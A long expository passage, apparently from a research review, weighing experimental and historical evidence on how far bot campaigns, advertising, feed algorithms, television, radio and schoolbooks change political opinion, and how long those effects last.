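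Suppose a voter gives the government 8 out of 10 for its handling of the economy and 3 out of 10 for immigration. If the economy counts for 70 percent of her overall judgement and immigration for 30 percent, her overall score is 6.5. After weeks of headlines about refugees, the economy counts for only 40 percent and immigration for 60 percent, so her overall score falls to 5, even though her view of the government's record on each issue hasn't changed. Political scientists call this priming. In television experiments published in 1982, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder found that viewers who had seen extra stories on an issue gave it more weight in judging President Carter.

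Politicians may also respond to what looks like public demand. The people behind the Turkish appeals for jobs and pardons probably thought that officials or journalists watched the trending list. One slogan, "No pardon, no votes", was a threat to politicians that was made to look as if it came from prisoners' relatives. But Elmas and colleagues did not measure whether any appeal succeeded. Officials also had good reason to distrust the list, because the government's own supporters were among the biggest political users of fake trends.

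A campaign can also attract attention without winning the vote. "Because they stole" targeted Ekrem İmamoğlu, the opposition's candidate in Istanbul, who won the rerun. His opponents may even have helped him by keeping him in the news. Priming works only if the issue favours the side that promotes it, and organisers can misjudge which issues do.

### How long the shift lasts

Most of the direct evidence shows attention fading quickly. A fake trend typically left the trending list in under two hours, and the extra tweets it caused faded even sooner. Page views of the American articles fell by 95.7 percent between the first day and the sixth, and by then the extra discussion had also disappeared.

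A campaign that runs for years can keep producing new bursts of attention, so no single burst needs to last. The American experiment allows a rough calculation. If small outlets published a similar group of articles every day, each day's conversation would include the full effect of that day's articles and the fading effects of the previous ones. These would add up to the same 62.7 percent, so discussion would level off at about 63 percent above normal after a week, then return to normal within a week of the last article. This figure is optimistic for the campaigner because it assumes that readers never tire of the subject. Venezuela's government announced a new hashtag every day, as if it expected attention to fade, although a trending list that favours new keywords would also explain the habit.

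Attention that lasts only a few days may still matter just before an election or a vote in parliament. It might also change people's priorities in the longer term, but none of these studies asked people about their priorities before and after a campaign. A randomised experiment with the feed on X, formerly Twitter, found changes in users' political priorities, but those users saw the feed every day, not in a single burst.

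People can also later mistake a fake trend for evidence of what the public thought. In 2020, scholars were still analysing "Syrians get out" as an example of online racism, two years after hijacked or automated accounts had put it on the trending list.

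## Randomised experiments with political messages and feeds

Randomly choosing who sees a real bot campaign would settle many of the doubts about the surveys and natural experiments, but researchers can rarely do this. Most randomised experiments instead test something that resembles part of a campaign, such as advertisements, added votes on comments or a change to a social media feed.

### Contact from campaigns

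The strongest modern evidence for minimal effects comes from American elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones. In a typical experiment, a real campaign sends leaflets, phone calls, advertisements or canvassers to a randomly chosen part of its list of voters. Researchers then use surveys or precinct results to compare that group's votes with those of voters the campaign did not contact.

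Campaign contact in the last two months before a general election moved the vote by an average of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Kalla and Broockman put this at about one vote for every 800 people contacted, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. But one mail experiment supplies roughly 70 percent of the weight in the average, because it was much more precise than the others. Without it, the average is about 0.4 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 1.2. The effect is small either way, but the conclusion that it is zero depends heavily on that experiment.

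The earlier studies of phone calls and doorstep visits were too imprecise to draw firm conclusions from, so Kalla and Broockman ran their own with Working America, which sends canvassers door to door. Their experiments made the evidence on personal contact more than ten times as precise, and nearly all found no effect on election-day votes.

Kalla and Broockman argue that by the last weeks of a campaign, voters have already heard the arguments and remembered what they care about, and that party labels decide most votes. Results from other elections fit this explanation. Contact moved the vote by an average of 3.2 points in ballot measures, which have no party labels, and by 4.5 points in primaries, though the interval for primaries runs from −1.4 to 10.4. A bot campaign may therefore have more room to persuade on an unfamiliar issue, or in a country where voters learn little from party labels,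 than in an American general election.

These experiments avoid the problem Bartels raised about the Erie County study, that evenly matched campaigns can hide each other's effects. Voters are chosen at random to receive a message, so an opponent cannot aim its reply at only those voters. But the experiments measure the effect of adding one contact to everything else a voter hears, not the effect of one side dominating the conversation for years, as Venezuela's government did on Twitter.

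Some campaigns found voters they could persuade. Working America ran experiments early in the election cycle to learn which kinds of voters responded, then concentrated on them. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls and intuition, according to a summary by Kalla and Broockman. To copy this method, bot operators would need to measure how people intend to vote, but they usually see only likes, replies and reposts.

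### Advertisements and how fast their effects fade

A small average effect could hide large effects on particular people or from particular messages. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tests this with experiments run during the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, the researchers recruited a new sample of Americans. They showed current campaign advertisements to a random part of the sample and a car insurance advertisement to the rest, then gave everyone a short survey. The experiments covered 49 political advertisements and 34,000 people.

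On average, an advertisement moved viewers' opinion of its target by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, about the same as one viewer in 20 moving by a single point. The effect on vote choice was 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Viewers had just watched the advertisement, so these figures should be close to the most that a single viewing achieves.

The effects varied little between Democrats and Republicans, between attacks and promotions, or between battleground states and the rest. But the evidence that everyone responds alike is weaker than it first appeared. *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects a p-value from 0.96 to 0.096 in a test of whether different groups of viewers responded alike on vote choice. If they did respond alike, chance would produce differences at least this large about 10 percent of the time, not 96 percent. The equivalent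 test for opinion of the candidates did find differences between groups, though none of them was large.

Even these small effects may not last. Kalla and Broockman collected experiments in which campaigns contacted voters more than two months before an election. When researchers measured the effect immediately, it averaged 2.13 points. When they waited, it averaged −0.59. Two of the experiments have both measurements:

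| Early contact | Effect measured at once | Effect measured later |
|---|---|---|
| Television advertisements | 5.44 points | −0.17 points |
| Mail | 3.04 points | −0.66 points |

In both cases, the best estimate is that none of the effect lasted. The later measurements are imprecise, though, and the interval for television reaches 2.61 points, so nearly half of the initial effect could have survived. But small effects would add up to much over a long campaign only if most of each one lasted, and there is no evidence of that in these experiments.

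Digital advertisements give similar results. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomly assigned precincts to receive online advertisements, which drew more than 1.1 million views, and found only a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote.

### Eight months of advertising

The American pollster Mark Mellman has objected that most such experiments give people too little exposure to matter. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) is the best answer so far. It studied an eight-month social media advertising campaign in 2020, in which Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, spent $8.9 million against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states. Acronym excluded a randomly chosen group of voters from its advertising lists throughout the campaign.

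The analysis covers 1,999,282 voters aged 18 to 55. Acronym chose people with middling scores for likely Trump support and likely turnout because it thought they could be persuaded. Most of them paid little attention to politics. Facebook matched about 60 percent of the targeted voters to accounts, and those people received an average of 754 advertisements each, about three a day.

Overall turnout was 0.06 percentage points lower among the targeted voters than in the control group, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.17. The campaign seemed to raise turnout by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and lower it by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The 0.7-point difference between these effects was only just statistically significant.

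The gap was larger in early voting, at 1.0 points, and was slightly reversed among people who voted in person. Some of the early votes may therefore have come from people who would otherwise have voted on election day. The researchers had not planned this comparison and treated it as exploratory.

Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025), in *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*, reproduced the original results from the same data. Using a machine-learning method called a causal forest, they found larger effects, including a significant effect on overall turnout. They attribute the difference to the method and do not think it undermines the original findings. The simpler original analysis is more reliable for the average effect because comparing randomly chosen groups needs little modelling.

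Acronym spent about 60 times the $150,000 that Russia spent on Facebook advertisements in 2016. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the Russian advertisements could not plausibly have changed turnout enough to decide that election. Their conclusion does not cover the ordinary posts of Russian accounts, which were free and reached far more people. The experiment also did not measure which candidate people voted for, so it cannot show whether 754 advertisements changed anyone's choice.

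### Reaching most of an electorate

An experiment in Mexico found much larger effects. *Mass Political Information on Social Media* (Enríquez, Larreguy and colleagues, 2024) studied Facebook advertisements that Borde Político, a transparency group, ran in the week before the 2018 municipal elections. The 26-second videos reported how much irregular spending the federal auditor had found in each municipality.

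The researchers randomly divided 128 municipalities into three groups. In one group nobody received the advertisements, in another Borde Político targeted 20 percent of the electorate, and in the third it targeted 80 percent. They also randomly chose which neighbourhoods to target within each municipality, to see whether the message spread to untargeted ones.

Where the auditor had found little or nothing wrong, the mayor's party gained 6 to 7 points in the targeted precincts. The gain depended on how much of the municipality Borde Político had covered:

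| Share of electorate targeted | Gain in targeted precincts | Gain in untargeted precincts nearby |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2–3 points | Negligible |
| 80% | 7–8 points | Almost as large as in targeted precincts |

Only about 15 percent of the targeted adults watched at least three seconds of a video. For those viewers alone to produce a gain of 7 or 8 points, roughly half of them would have had to change their vote, which is hard to believe. Enríquez and colleagues argue that most of the effect came from people talking to one another or settling on a common choice. The effects were larger in municipalities where residents were more likely to be Facebook friends, which supports this explanation. The researchers found no sign that politicians or news outlets had responded to the campaign.

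The size of the effect is uncertain because only about half of the 128 municipalities had a mayor with a clean record. The main comparison therefore uses roughly 64 municipalities divided among three groups, and a few unusual local races could noticeably change the estimate. Parties with worse records did not lose a statistically significant share of the vote.

The advertisements also gave voters new information about local politicians, came from a non-partisan group and cited an independent auditor, advantages that a covert campaign usually lacks. A bot network can pretend to be independent, but it has to keep hiding who runs it.

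The finding still shows a weakness in experiments that randomise individuals, which miss any effect that spreads to the control group. Acronym's campaign could have had such an effect, although it targeted only about 11 percent of registered voters in the five states, well below even the lower level in Mexico. A government that reaches most of its citizens for years is closer to the 80 percent level in Mexico, and no American experiment has tested coverage on that scale.

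### Experiments on false popularity

Bots also make messages look popular, and researchers can imitate this by adding fake votes at random. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor did so for five months on a news site similar to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. Of the 101,281 comments in the study, some received one fake up-vote as soon as they appeared, some received a fake down-vote, and the rest served as controls.

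MIT News reported when the study came out in 2013 that a fake up-vote on a comment made the next person to see it 32 percent more likely to vote it up. If 50 of every 1,000 viewers would normally have voted a comment up, 66 would do so after a fake up-vote. The final ratings of these comments were 25 percent higher on average. Fake down-votes had no such lasting effect because other users corrected them.

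Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes voting as path dependent because an early vote changes later ones, which change the votes after them. The effect appeared under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics or general news. Duncan Watts, a Microsoft researcher who had studied social influence, questioned whether the preference for positive votes was specific to this site.

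The experiment is good evidence that a small amount of false popularity can grow, and it suggests that early fake votes have more effect than late ones. However, it measured ratings, and clicking an arrow takes almost no effort. Part of the increase came from more people voting, which doesn't require anyone to change their mind. When Zhang and Ng asked students about their own priorities, seeing a trending list had only a small effect.

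Hardly any experiments have used real bots on a real platform. Askari, Chhabra and colleagues ran one on Twitter for two weeks in early 2023 (*Incentivizing News Consumption on Social Media Platforms Using Large Language Models*, 2024). They randomly assigned 28,457 Americans who tweeted about sports, entertainment or lifestyle to receive replies from bots with female names, replies from bots with male names, or no replies. The 28 bots used GPT-2, an early language model, to comment on a user's tweet. Each reply also linked to a reputable news outlet and suggested following it.

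The bots sent 28,211 replies and received 241 in return. Users who received replies followed about 0.7 more news accounts than the control group, compared with an average of nearly 14 beforehand. Users who heard from the female bots also liked slightly more news posts. All the effects were below 0.1 standard deviations, and they came mainly from people who already tweeted about politics. The bots did not lead people to share more news or post more about politics.

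Even the small increase in following is doubtful. It appeared only when the researchers excluded users in the treatment group who had received no reply and reweighted the rest to resemble the control group. They also had complete records of followed accounts for only 11,254 people.

The bots also sent few replies. Many users tweeted nothing that would trigger one during the two weeks, and those who did received only two or three on average. The experiment therefore shows that a few polite suggestions from strangers change little. The researchers did not measure political attitudes, and their bots did not argue for anything, unlike the AI systems in later experiments on persuasive conversation.

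### Turning a feed's algorithm on and off

A social media feed is the stream of posts a person sees on opening the app. A chronological feed shows the latest posts from accounts the person follows. An algorithmic feed reorders these posts, hides some and adds others from accounts the person does not follow, largely according to what the platform predicts will hold attention. Bot operators try to exploit this ranking, so the effect of the algorithm gives some idea of what bots could achieve through it.

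During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. The change altered the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Many readers took this as evidence that the algorithms had little political influence.

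Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on and off. In the summer of 2023 they recruited active American users of X, 76 percent of whom were already using the algorithmic feed. They paid each participant to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

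Of the 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed, some switched to the algorithm. Issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration, crime and inflation, made up a larger share of their top priorities than of those of people who did not switch, by 4.7 percentage points (interval 0.7 to 8.7). An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

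Switching the algorithm off changed none of these attitudes, although that test had 3,759 people and should have detected a smaller effect. The averages for the four groups show the contrast:

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed with algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican issues as a share of top priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
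| Considers investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

After seven weeks, people new to the algorithm gave much the same answers as people who had been using it all along. This would be consistent with an early effect that then levelled off. The evidence is weak, because the people who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news, and might have answered differently for reasons other than the algorithm.

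Gauthier and colleagues propose an explanation for the lack of reversal. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative political activists and 58 percent fewer by news organisations. Some users began to follow the activists, and 11.7 percent of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0 percent of those who did not. Posts by conservative accounts were also about 60 percent more common in the chronological feeds of people who had spent the seven weeks with the algorithm than in those of people who had not. A person who later turned the algorithm off would keep seeing these posts.

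This weakens switch-off experiments as evidence about long-run effects. Someone who has used an algorithmic feed for years may already have followed the accounts and formed the opinions it encouraged. Turning off the algorithm then removes only the effects that depend on new exposure, so a result of zero could mean either that the algorithm never had an effect or that its effect lasted after it was turned off. Studies of bot deletions have the same limitation.

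The evidence for lasting influence is indirect. Gauthier and colleagues compared newly exposed users with a different group that had chosen the algorithm earlier, and they acknowledge that the two groups could differ in personality or other unrecorded traits. They did not move the newly exposed users back to a chronological feed and survey them again, so they could not measure whether the effect lasted. The positive results also come from the smaller experiment, and several only just reached statistical significance. Ramón Salaverría, a journalism professor quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), notes that seven weeks can't show the effects of years on social media.

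Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether give the explanation some support, because those people also stop seeing the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. In another, during the 2020 election, deactivation reduced reported net votes for Trump, though the result missed the preset significance threshold.

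The X experiment tested a feed algorithm rather than bots. The algorithm chose much of what people saw every time they opened the app, mostly from accounts whose posts many real people had liked, whereas Russian posts were a small part of the feeds that Eady and colleagues examined. Bots might reach more people by getting the algorithm to show their posts. Posts in X's algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one, so fake likes could plausibly help a post get in, though Gauthier and colleagues did not test this.

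## Studies of years of exposure: radio, television, schoolbooks and mobile internet

Researchers do not appear to have tracked any population's beliefs through years of a bot campaign. Bail and colleagues came closest in their study of Russian trolls. They interviewed Americans only twice, about a month apart in late 2017, but they also had YouGov's records of where nearly all the same people had placed themselves between liberal and conservative at various times over about two years. In Venezuela, Mexico and the Philippines, nobody recorded which citizens saw the posts. *Five Myths About Influence Operations* draws on 25 million tweets from 9,071 accounts in seven state campaigns, and argues that most common claims about such campaigns rest on single cases or on comparisons without proper controls. Tweet archives like this one show what the accounts posted, but not what readers came to believe.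 The political scientist Jacob Shapiro said in a lecture summarised in CREST's *Disinformation* (2025) that there is little evidence of major effects from covert online campaigns. That could mean the effects are small, or that few researchers have been able to look for them over long periods.

Studies of older media are the closest substitute for studies of long-running bot campaigns. Hills blocked a television signal in one valley but not in the next, American cable companies signed contracts with a new channel in different years, and Chinese provinces changed their schoolbooks at different times. These accidents of geography and timing gave some people years more exposure than others, and researchers can compare their votes and opinions long afterwards. The spread of mobile internet allows similar comparisons, which researchers have used mainly to study confidence in governments.

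### Channels that people kept watching

The Fox News Channel launched in October 1996, and by 2000 it was available in about a fifth of American towns with cable. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan compared the change in the Republican presidential vote between 1996 and 2000 in 9,256 towns. The Republican share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox than in towns without it. Before Fox launched, the vote had moved in parallel in the two groups of towns. About 35 percent of households could get the channel, so the estimated national gain for Republicans was 0.15 to 0.2 points, or some 200,000 votes.

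The effect on actual viewers was larger. Fox won over 3 to 8 percent of its non-Republican viewers, counting anyone who had watched in the past week, or 11 to 28 percent, counting those who had watched for at least one full half-hour.

Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that nearly 40 percent of the towns DellaVigna and Kaplan had counted as lacking Fox in 2000 actually had it. With better data, the estimated effect fell to between 0.26 and 0.36 points. Random mistakes about who had the channel would normally make the estimate too small, so correcting them should have raised it. The drop suggests the mistakes were not random.

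Martin and Yurukoglu used another accident, Fox News's channel number on the local cable system. People watch a channel more at number 25 than at number 65, and the number often depended on when the cable company had a free slot. Fox News's cable number did not predict how much local satellite subscribers watched it. Satellite subscribers all see the same national line-up, so this is good evidence that low numbers did not go to places that already liked Fox News. A substantially lower number led to about 2.5 more minutes of viewing a week, which raised the Republican vote by 0.3 points among the people who watched more because of the lower number.

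They used these results to build a model in which viewers' opinions drift towards the political positions of the channels they watch, which makes them like those channels more. In the model, removing Fox would have cut the Republican presidential vote share by 0.46 percentage points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. They attribute the growing effect to a larger audience and more conservative coverage.

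The figure for 2000 is close to the corrected comparison of towns. The later figures can't be checked this way, because by then almost every cable system carried Fox. They also require a long extrapolation. If an extra 2.5 minutes of viewing a week adds 0.3 points, an extra hour adds about 7, but only if each additional 2.5 minutes persuades as well as the first.

The Fox effect did not shrink between 2000 and 2004, according to DellaVigna and Kaplan. This is evidence against the idea that viewers learn to discount a slanted source within a few years. But people in the towns with Fox could still watch it every evening, so the finding does not show that the effect would last after they stopped watching.

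Television had a much larger effect in Russia in 1999, when only one national channel was independent of the government. About three-quarters of the population could receive it. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, estimate that the channel cut the government party's vote by 8.9 points, more than ten times the Fox effect in 2000. One likely reason is that viewers had no other independent national channel. Russian voters' party loyalties were also newer than Americans', which probably made them easier to change.

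Analog signals carry Russian state television into Ukraine, where the terrain lets some settlements receive it clearly and blocks it from neighbouring ones. Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018), in *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, used these differences to study Ukraine's 2014 elections, held soon after Russia annexed Crimea. Russian television raised support for pro-Russian politicians among people who already leaned that way. It either had no effect on opponents of Russia or pushed them further away. Survey answers showed that it changed attitudes rather than only raising turnout among sympathisers.

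The average effect can therefore be zero even when a channel changes people's minds. Suppose a channel moves 5 of every 100 sympathisers towards Russia and 5 of every 100 opponents away from it. In a region with 70 sympathisers for every 30 opponents, the pro-Russian side gains 2 votes in 100. In an evenly split region it gains nothing, although the channel has changed just as many minds and left the two camps further apart. Peisakhin and Rozenas studied a region with a history of voting for pro-Russian candidates, so the overall effect there favoured the pro-Russian side. Both elections took place within a single year, so the results do not show how long the effect lasted.

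### Effects that outlived the exposure

Some Italian towns received Silvio Berlusconi's television network, Mediaset, earlier than others. In 1985 it reached about half of Italians with a good signal. A government decree then allowed it to expand, and by 1990 it reached 98 percent. Until 1991 it carried no news, only soap operas, cartoons, quiz shows, films and sport. Berlusconi founded his party, Forza Italia, in December 1993.

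Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2017), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, used the position and power of 1,710 transmitters to calculate how strong Mediaset's 1985 signal was in each of Italy's 8,100 municipalities, and how strong it would have been without hills in the way. They then compared municipalities in the same area whose signals differed only because of the hills, and found that early access to Mediaset raised Forza Italia's vote by about 1 percentage point in 1994. The effect lasted through five elections, until 2008. Early access was unrelated to how municipalities had voted before Mediaset, so an existing political difference is an unlikely cause.

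Some areas got Mediaset only a few years before others, and everyone had it by 1990. If the gap between them had then closed by even 10 percent a year, a 1-point lead in 1994 would have shrunk to about 0.2 points by 2008, probably too small to detect. The effects of ordinary persuasion are unlikely to last as well as this gap did. Durante and colleagues propose other explanations, which differ by viewers' age.

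The effect was close to 10 points among people who first had access before the age of 10 or from the age of 55. Those who first had access as children scored worse on reading and arithmetic tests as adults, took less interest in politics and joined fewer voluntary associations. Forza Italia was especially popular among less educated and less politically engaged voters, and Berlusconi spoke more simply than other party leaders. The older viewers grew attached to the channels and kept watching when pro-Berlusconi news began. For them, the lasting effect was probably a viewing habit that exposed them to fresh persuasion each evening.

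By 2013 Forza Italia's advantage had vanished, but municipalities with early access gave more votes to the Five Star Movement, a new party led by the comedian Beppe Grillo. Durante and colleagues conclude that entertainment television made voters more open to populists in general. This is plausible, but they reached this conclusion after seeing the results, and a party that won 25.5 percent of the vote at its first national election attracted many kinds of voters. The entertainment programmes also had no political message, so the Italian case shows that media exposure can have lasting political effects, but not that propaganda does.

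In *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) found that radio propaganda helped the Nazis recruit party members while they were consolidating their dictatorship. Later broadcasts led ordinary citizens to commit anti-Semitic acts and to denounce Jews to the authorities. The broadcasts worked best where anti-Semitism had historically been strong and backfired where it had been weak.

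Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for effects of Nazi indoctrination half a century later, using surveys from 1996 and 2006 of 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities. They classified people as committed anti-Semites if they gave one of the two most extreme answers on a seven-point scale to each of three questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world. About 10 percent of Germans born in the 1930s met this standard, more than double the share among people born in the decade before or after. After controlling for education and other personal characteristics, the share was 5.8 percentage points higher in the 1930s group than among everyone else.

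The low share among people born in the 1920s seems odd, since they spent longer in Nazi schools. Voigtländer and Voth found the expected effect among women born in that decade, but not among men. They suggest that the most fanatical young men volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which had very high casualties. In support, they found that in places with more anti-Semitic activity before the war, fewer men born in the 1920s had survived to take part in the surveys.

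Existing prejudice mattered a great deal. Several parties with a purely anti-Jewish programme stood in German elections between 1890 and 1912. For every 10 extra percentage points of the vote these parties won in a town, the share of committed anti-Semites was about 4.4 points higher among people born in the 1930s, but only about 0.4 points higher among people born at other times. The war and its aftermath could have embittered everyone who was a child in the 1940s, but that would not obviously explain why the difference was larger in towns that had voted for anti-Semites before 1914. Parental influence is harder to rule out, because prejudiced families could have reinforced what schools taught.

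Anti-Semitism among people who grew up under the regime did not rise more in towns with more radio subscribers, cinema seats or Nazi party members per head. Voigtländer and Voth therefore attribute most of the rise to schools and the Hitler Youth, which reached children everywhere. Membership of the Hitler Youth was compulsory, and 45 of the 105 pages in its official teaching handbook were about racial ideology.

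This is compatible with the finding that radio mattered in the 1930s. Adena and colleagues measured what people did at the time, such as joining the party or denouncing a neighbour, while Voigtländer and Voth measured the beliefs that people who were children then held 50 or 60 years later. Radio could have incited adults without having a lasting effect on children's beliefs. Subscriber numbers are also a rough measure of listening, since neighbours could share a set.

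China provides a more recent example of schooling, and a cleaner comparison. Nearly all Chinese provinces introduced new high school textbooks, the first four in 2004 and the last five in 2010. The government openly wanted the politics textbook to shape students' views. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University who had entered high school between 2006 and 2009. They used a form of difference-in-differences, comparing the change in views from one school year to the next in provinces that had just switched with the change in provinces that had not.

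Students taught from the new books trusted officials more and thought bribery was less common. They considered China more democratic but were more doubtful about unrestricted democracy and free markets. These changes all matched the government's aims. The books had no statistically significant effect on national identity. Attitudes to the environment shifted in the opposite direction to the one intended, perhaps because students saw environmental protection as a threat to economic growth, which the government also promoted.

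Effects on behaviour were weaker. Students who had used the new books were less likely to invest in stocks and bonds, which fits their doubts about markets, but their political activity did not change significantly. Cantoni and colleagues point out that students in Beijing had few chances to be politically active.

The textbook effects lasted at least into university, although the students had left school at most about four years earlier. Peking University admits some of the country's best students, who had presumably studied the textbooks closely. Other students might have changed less, or they might have changed more if they had fewer other sources of information.

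### Paying people to change their news

The textbook reform forced students to study the new material, but most people can choose what they watch and read. In two experiments, researchers paid people to choose differently.

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who had earlier found that campaign contact had almost no effect in American general elections, recruited about 800 regular Fox viewers in 2020. The viewers reported watching 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92 percent called themselves Republicans, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR, 2022). Broockman and Kalla paid more than 300 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead for about a month. The paid viewers watched nearly six hours of CNN a week. They correctly answered an average of 12.4 out of 15 quiz questions about its programmes, according to EGAP's *Priority Theme Spotlight*, so they had evidently watched closely.

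Three days after the payments stopped, the paid viewers' answers about politics and current events differed noticeably from those of the others. About two months later, most of the difference had gone. Broockman and Kalla, quoted in News Literacy Matters (2022), attributed this to the viewers mostly returning to their old habits. The experiment covered only Fox viewers switching to CNN, and the researchers did not have the money to test CNN viewers switching to Fox.

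An experiment in China had a more lasting result. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave students access to the uncensored internet. Access alone did not lead them to look for politically sensitive news. But students whom the researchers also encouraged to read it for a time kept reading after the encouragement ended, and their knowledge, beliefs and plans changed.

*Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from Stanford University's SCCEI, reports that the students were 42.4 percent more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and 64 percent more likely to consider studying abroad. These are relative increases, so the changes in percentage points were smaller. The students also became more pessimistic about China's economy and government. They passed on a little of what they learned to others,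 but Chen and Yang did not expect this to weaken censorship much.

The main difference between the two experiments is that the Fox viewers stopped watching CNN when the payments ended, while the Chinese students kept reading the blocked sites after the encouragement stopped. The Fox viewers already knew about CNN and disliked it, but many of the students had probably never seen what the blocked sites offered, and found that they wanted it. In both experiments, beliefs stayed changed only if the new reading or viewing habit lasted. If a campaign catches people's attention for a month but does not change their habits, most of its effect will therefore probably disappear.

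### When effects last

Effects lasted longest among people who were exposed when young, but age is hard to separate from the amount of exposure. German children heard Nazi teaching both in class and in the Hitler Youth, so they were exposed to much more of it than their parents. In Italy the effect was equally large among older viewers, which suggests that time spent watching matters as well as age. Surveys of adults, such as those used to study Russian trolls, could miss an effect that begins at 12 and influences voting at 20.

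A lack of rival sources seems to make persuasion stronger while it is going on. The Fox effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels, and the largest effect came from Russia's only independent channel. But rival sources weaken persuasion only if people use them. Chinese high school students could find other views online but still absorbed much of what the new textbook taught.

Messages that matched existing beliefs worked better in both Germany and Ukraine, and messages that clashed with them sometimes backfired. This fits Klapper's view that media mostly reinforce what people already think. But reinforcement can be politically important. In the German towns where anti-Semitic parties had once done well, schooling built on existing prejudice and greatly increased the number of committed anti-Semites.

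The evidence on length of exposure is less direct, because none of these researchers varied length alone. A month of CNN had little lasting effect and three years of textbooks had more, but the textbook readers were also younger and faced an exam at the end. Brief encouragement in China had lasting effects because students kept reading. Long exposure may therefore matter partly because it gives habits time to form.

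The bot campaigns differ in how many of these conditions they meet:

| Campaign | Young audience | Few rival sources | Fit with existing beliefs | Long exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela, government accounts | Partly | Partly | Poor outside the government's base | Yes, since about 2010 |
| Philippines, Marcos and Duterte networks | Partly | No | Good | Yes, since about 2016 |
| Mexico, pro-government bots | Partly | No | Mixed | Repeated short bursts |
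| United States, Russian accounts | No | No | Good, mostly strong Republicans | Several years, but few posts |

A lasting effect is most likely in the Philippines. The online networks there promoted a favourable view of the Marcos dictatorship that many Filipinos already held, and part of their audience was too young to remember the dictatorship. But newspapers and television often criticised the Marcos family, so voters could easily hear the other side.

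Venezuela's government had the time and resources for a long campaign, and state television showed the daily hashtag on screen, but most Venezuelans opposed the government. Based on the evidence from Ukraine, years of posts would mostly have strengthened its supporters' views and might have hardened its opponents'. That would fit DFRLab's view that the campaign was useful mainly for holding supporters together. Twitter's audience in Venezuela was also small, and many users were already interested in politics, so their opinions were unlikely to be as unformed as schoolchildren's.

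In this comparison, Mexico's bots seem the least likely to have had a lasting effect on beliefs. They were most active during protests, several parties could hire the same firms, and only about 6 percent of the population used Twitter in 2014. The bots may have disrupted the protests, but nothing in the studies of older media suggests that such short bursts of activity would change beliefs for years.

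### Captive audiences and crowded feeds

Bot campaigns differ most clearly from older media in how much attention they can get. Pupils in Nazi Germany could not skip lessons on race, and Chinese students had to pass an exam on the politics textbook. Berlusconi's network was for years the main source of television entertainment in Italy. A bot's post appears among hundreds of others, and a reader can scroll past it in a second.

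In the last month before the 2016 election, the average respondent in the study by Eady and colleagues had about 4 Russian posts a day in their feed. If each took five seconds to read, reading them all would take a little over two minutes a week, close to the 2.5 extra minutes of Fox that Martin and Yurukoglu linked to a gain of 0.3 points. Eady and colleagues could not have ruled out a gain of that size, because their upper limit was about 0.8 points.

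The resemblance is weaker than it looks, because the Russian posts went mostly to a few people, and disproportionately to strong Republicans, who could not be won over. The calculation still shows that the best survey of a troll campaign would not detect effects like Fox's.

Habits may also be weaker online. PolitiFact reports that Broockman and David Rothschild of Microsoft Research found Americans' partisan news habits to be more one-sided and more persistent on television than online. Someone who sees a slogan on a trending list may not see it again, unlike a viewer who hears the same channel's version of events for 14 hours a week. Bots are more likely to create repeated exposure where they help a human influencer gain followers, as in the Philippines, because those followers keep seeing the influencer's posts after the bots have stopped.

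One advantage bots have over a state broadcaster is that they can pass for ordinary citizens and make a view look popular. None of the studies of radio, television or schoolbooks tested the effect of this false popularity. It is unclear how much it adds to persuasion, since the Chinese students shifted towards the government's views even though the government had not hidden its role in their textbooks.

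## Studies of trust: what suspicion of manipulation does

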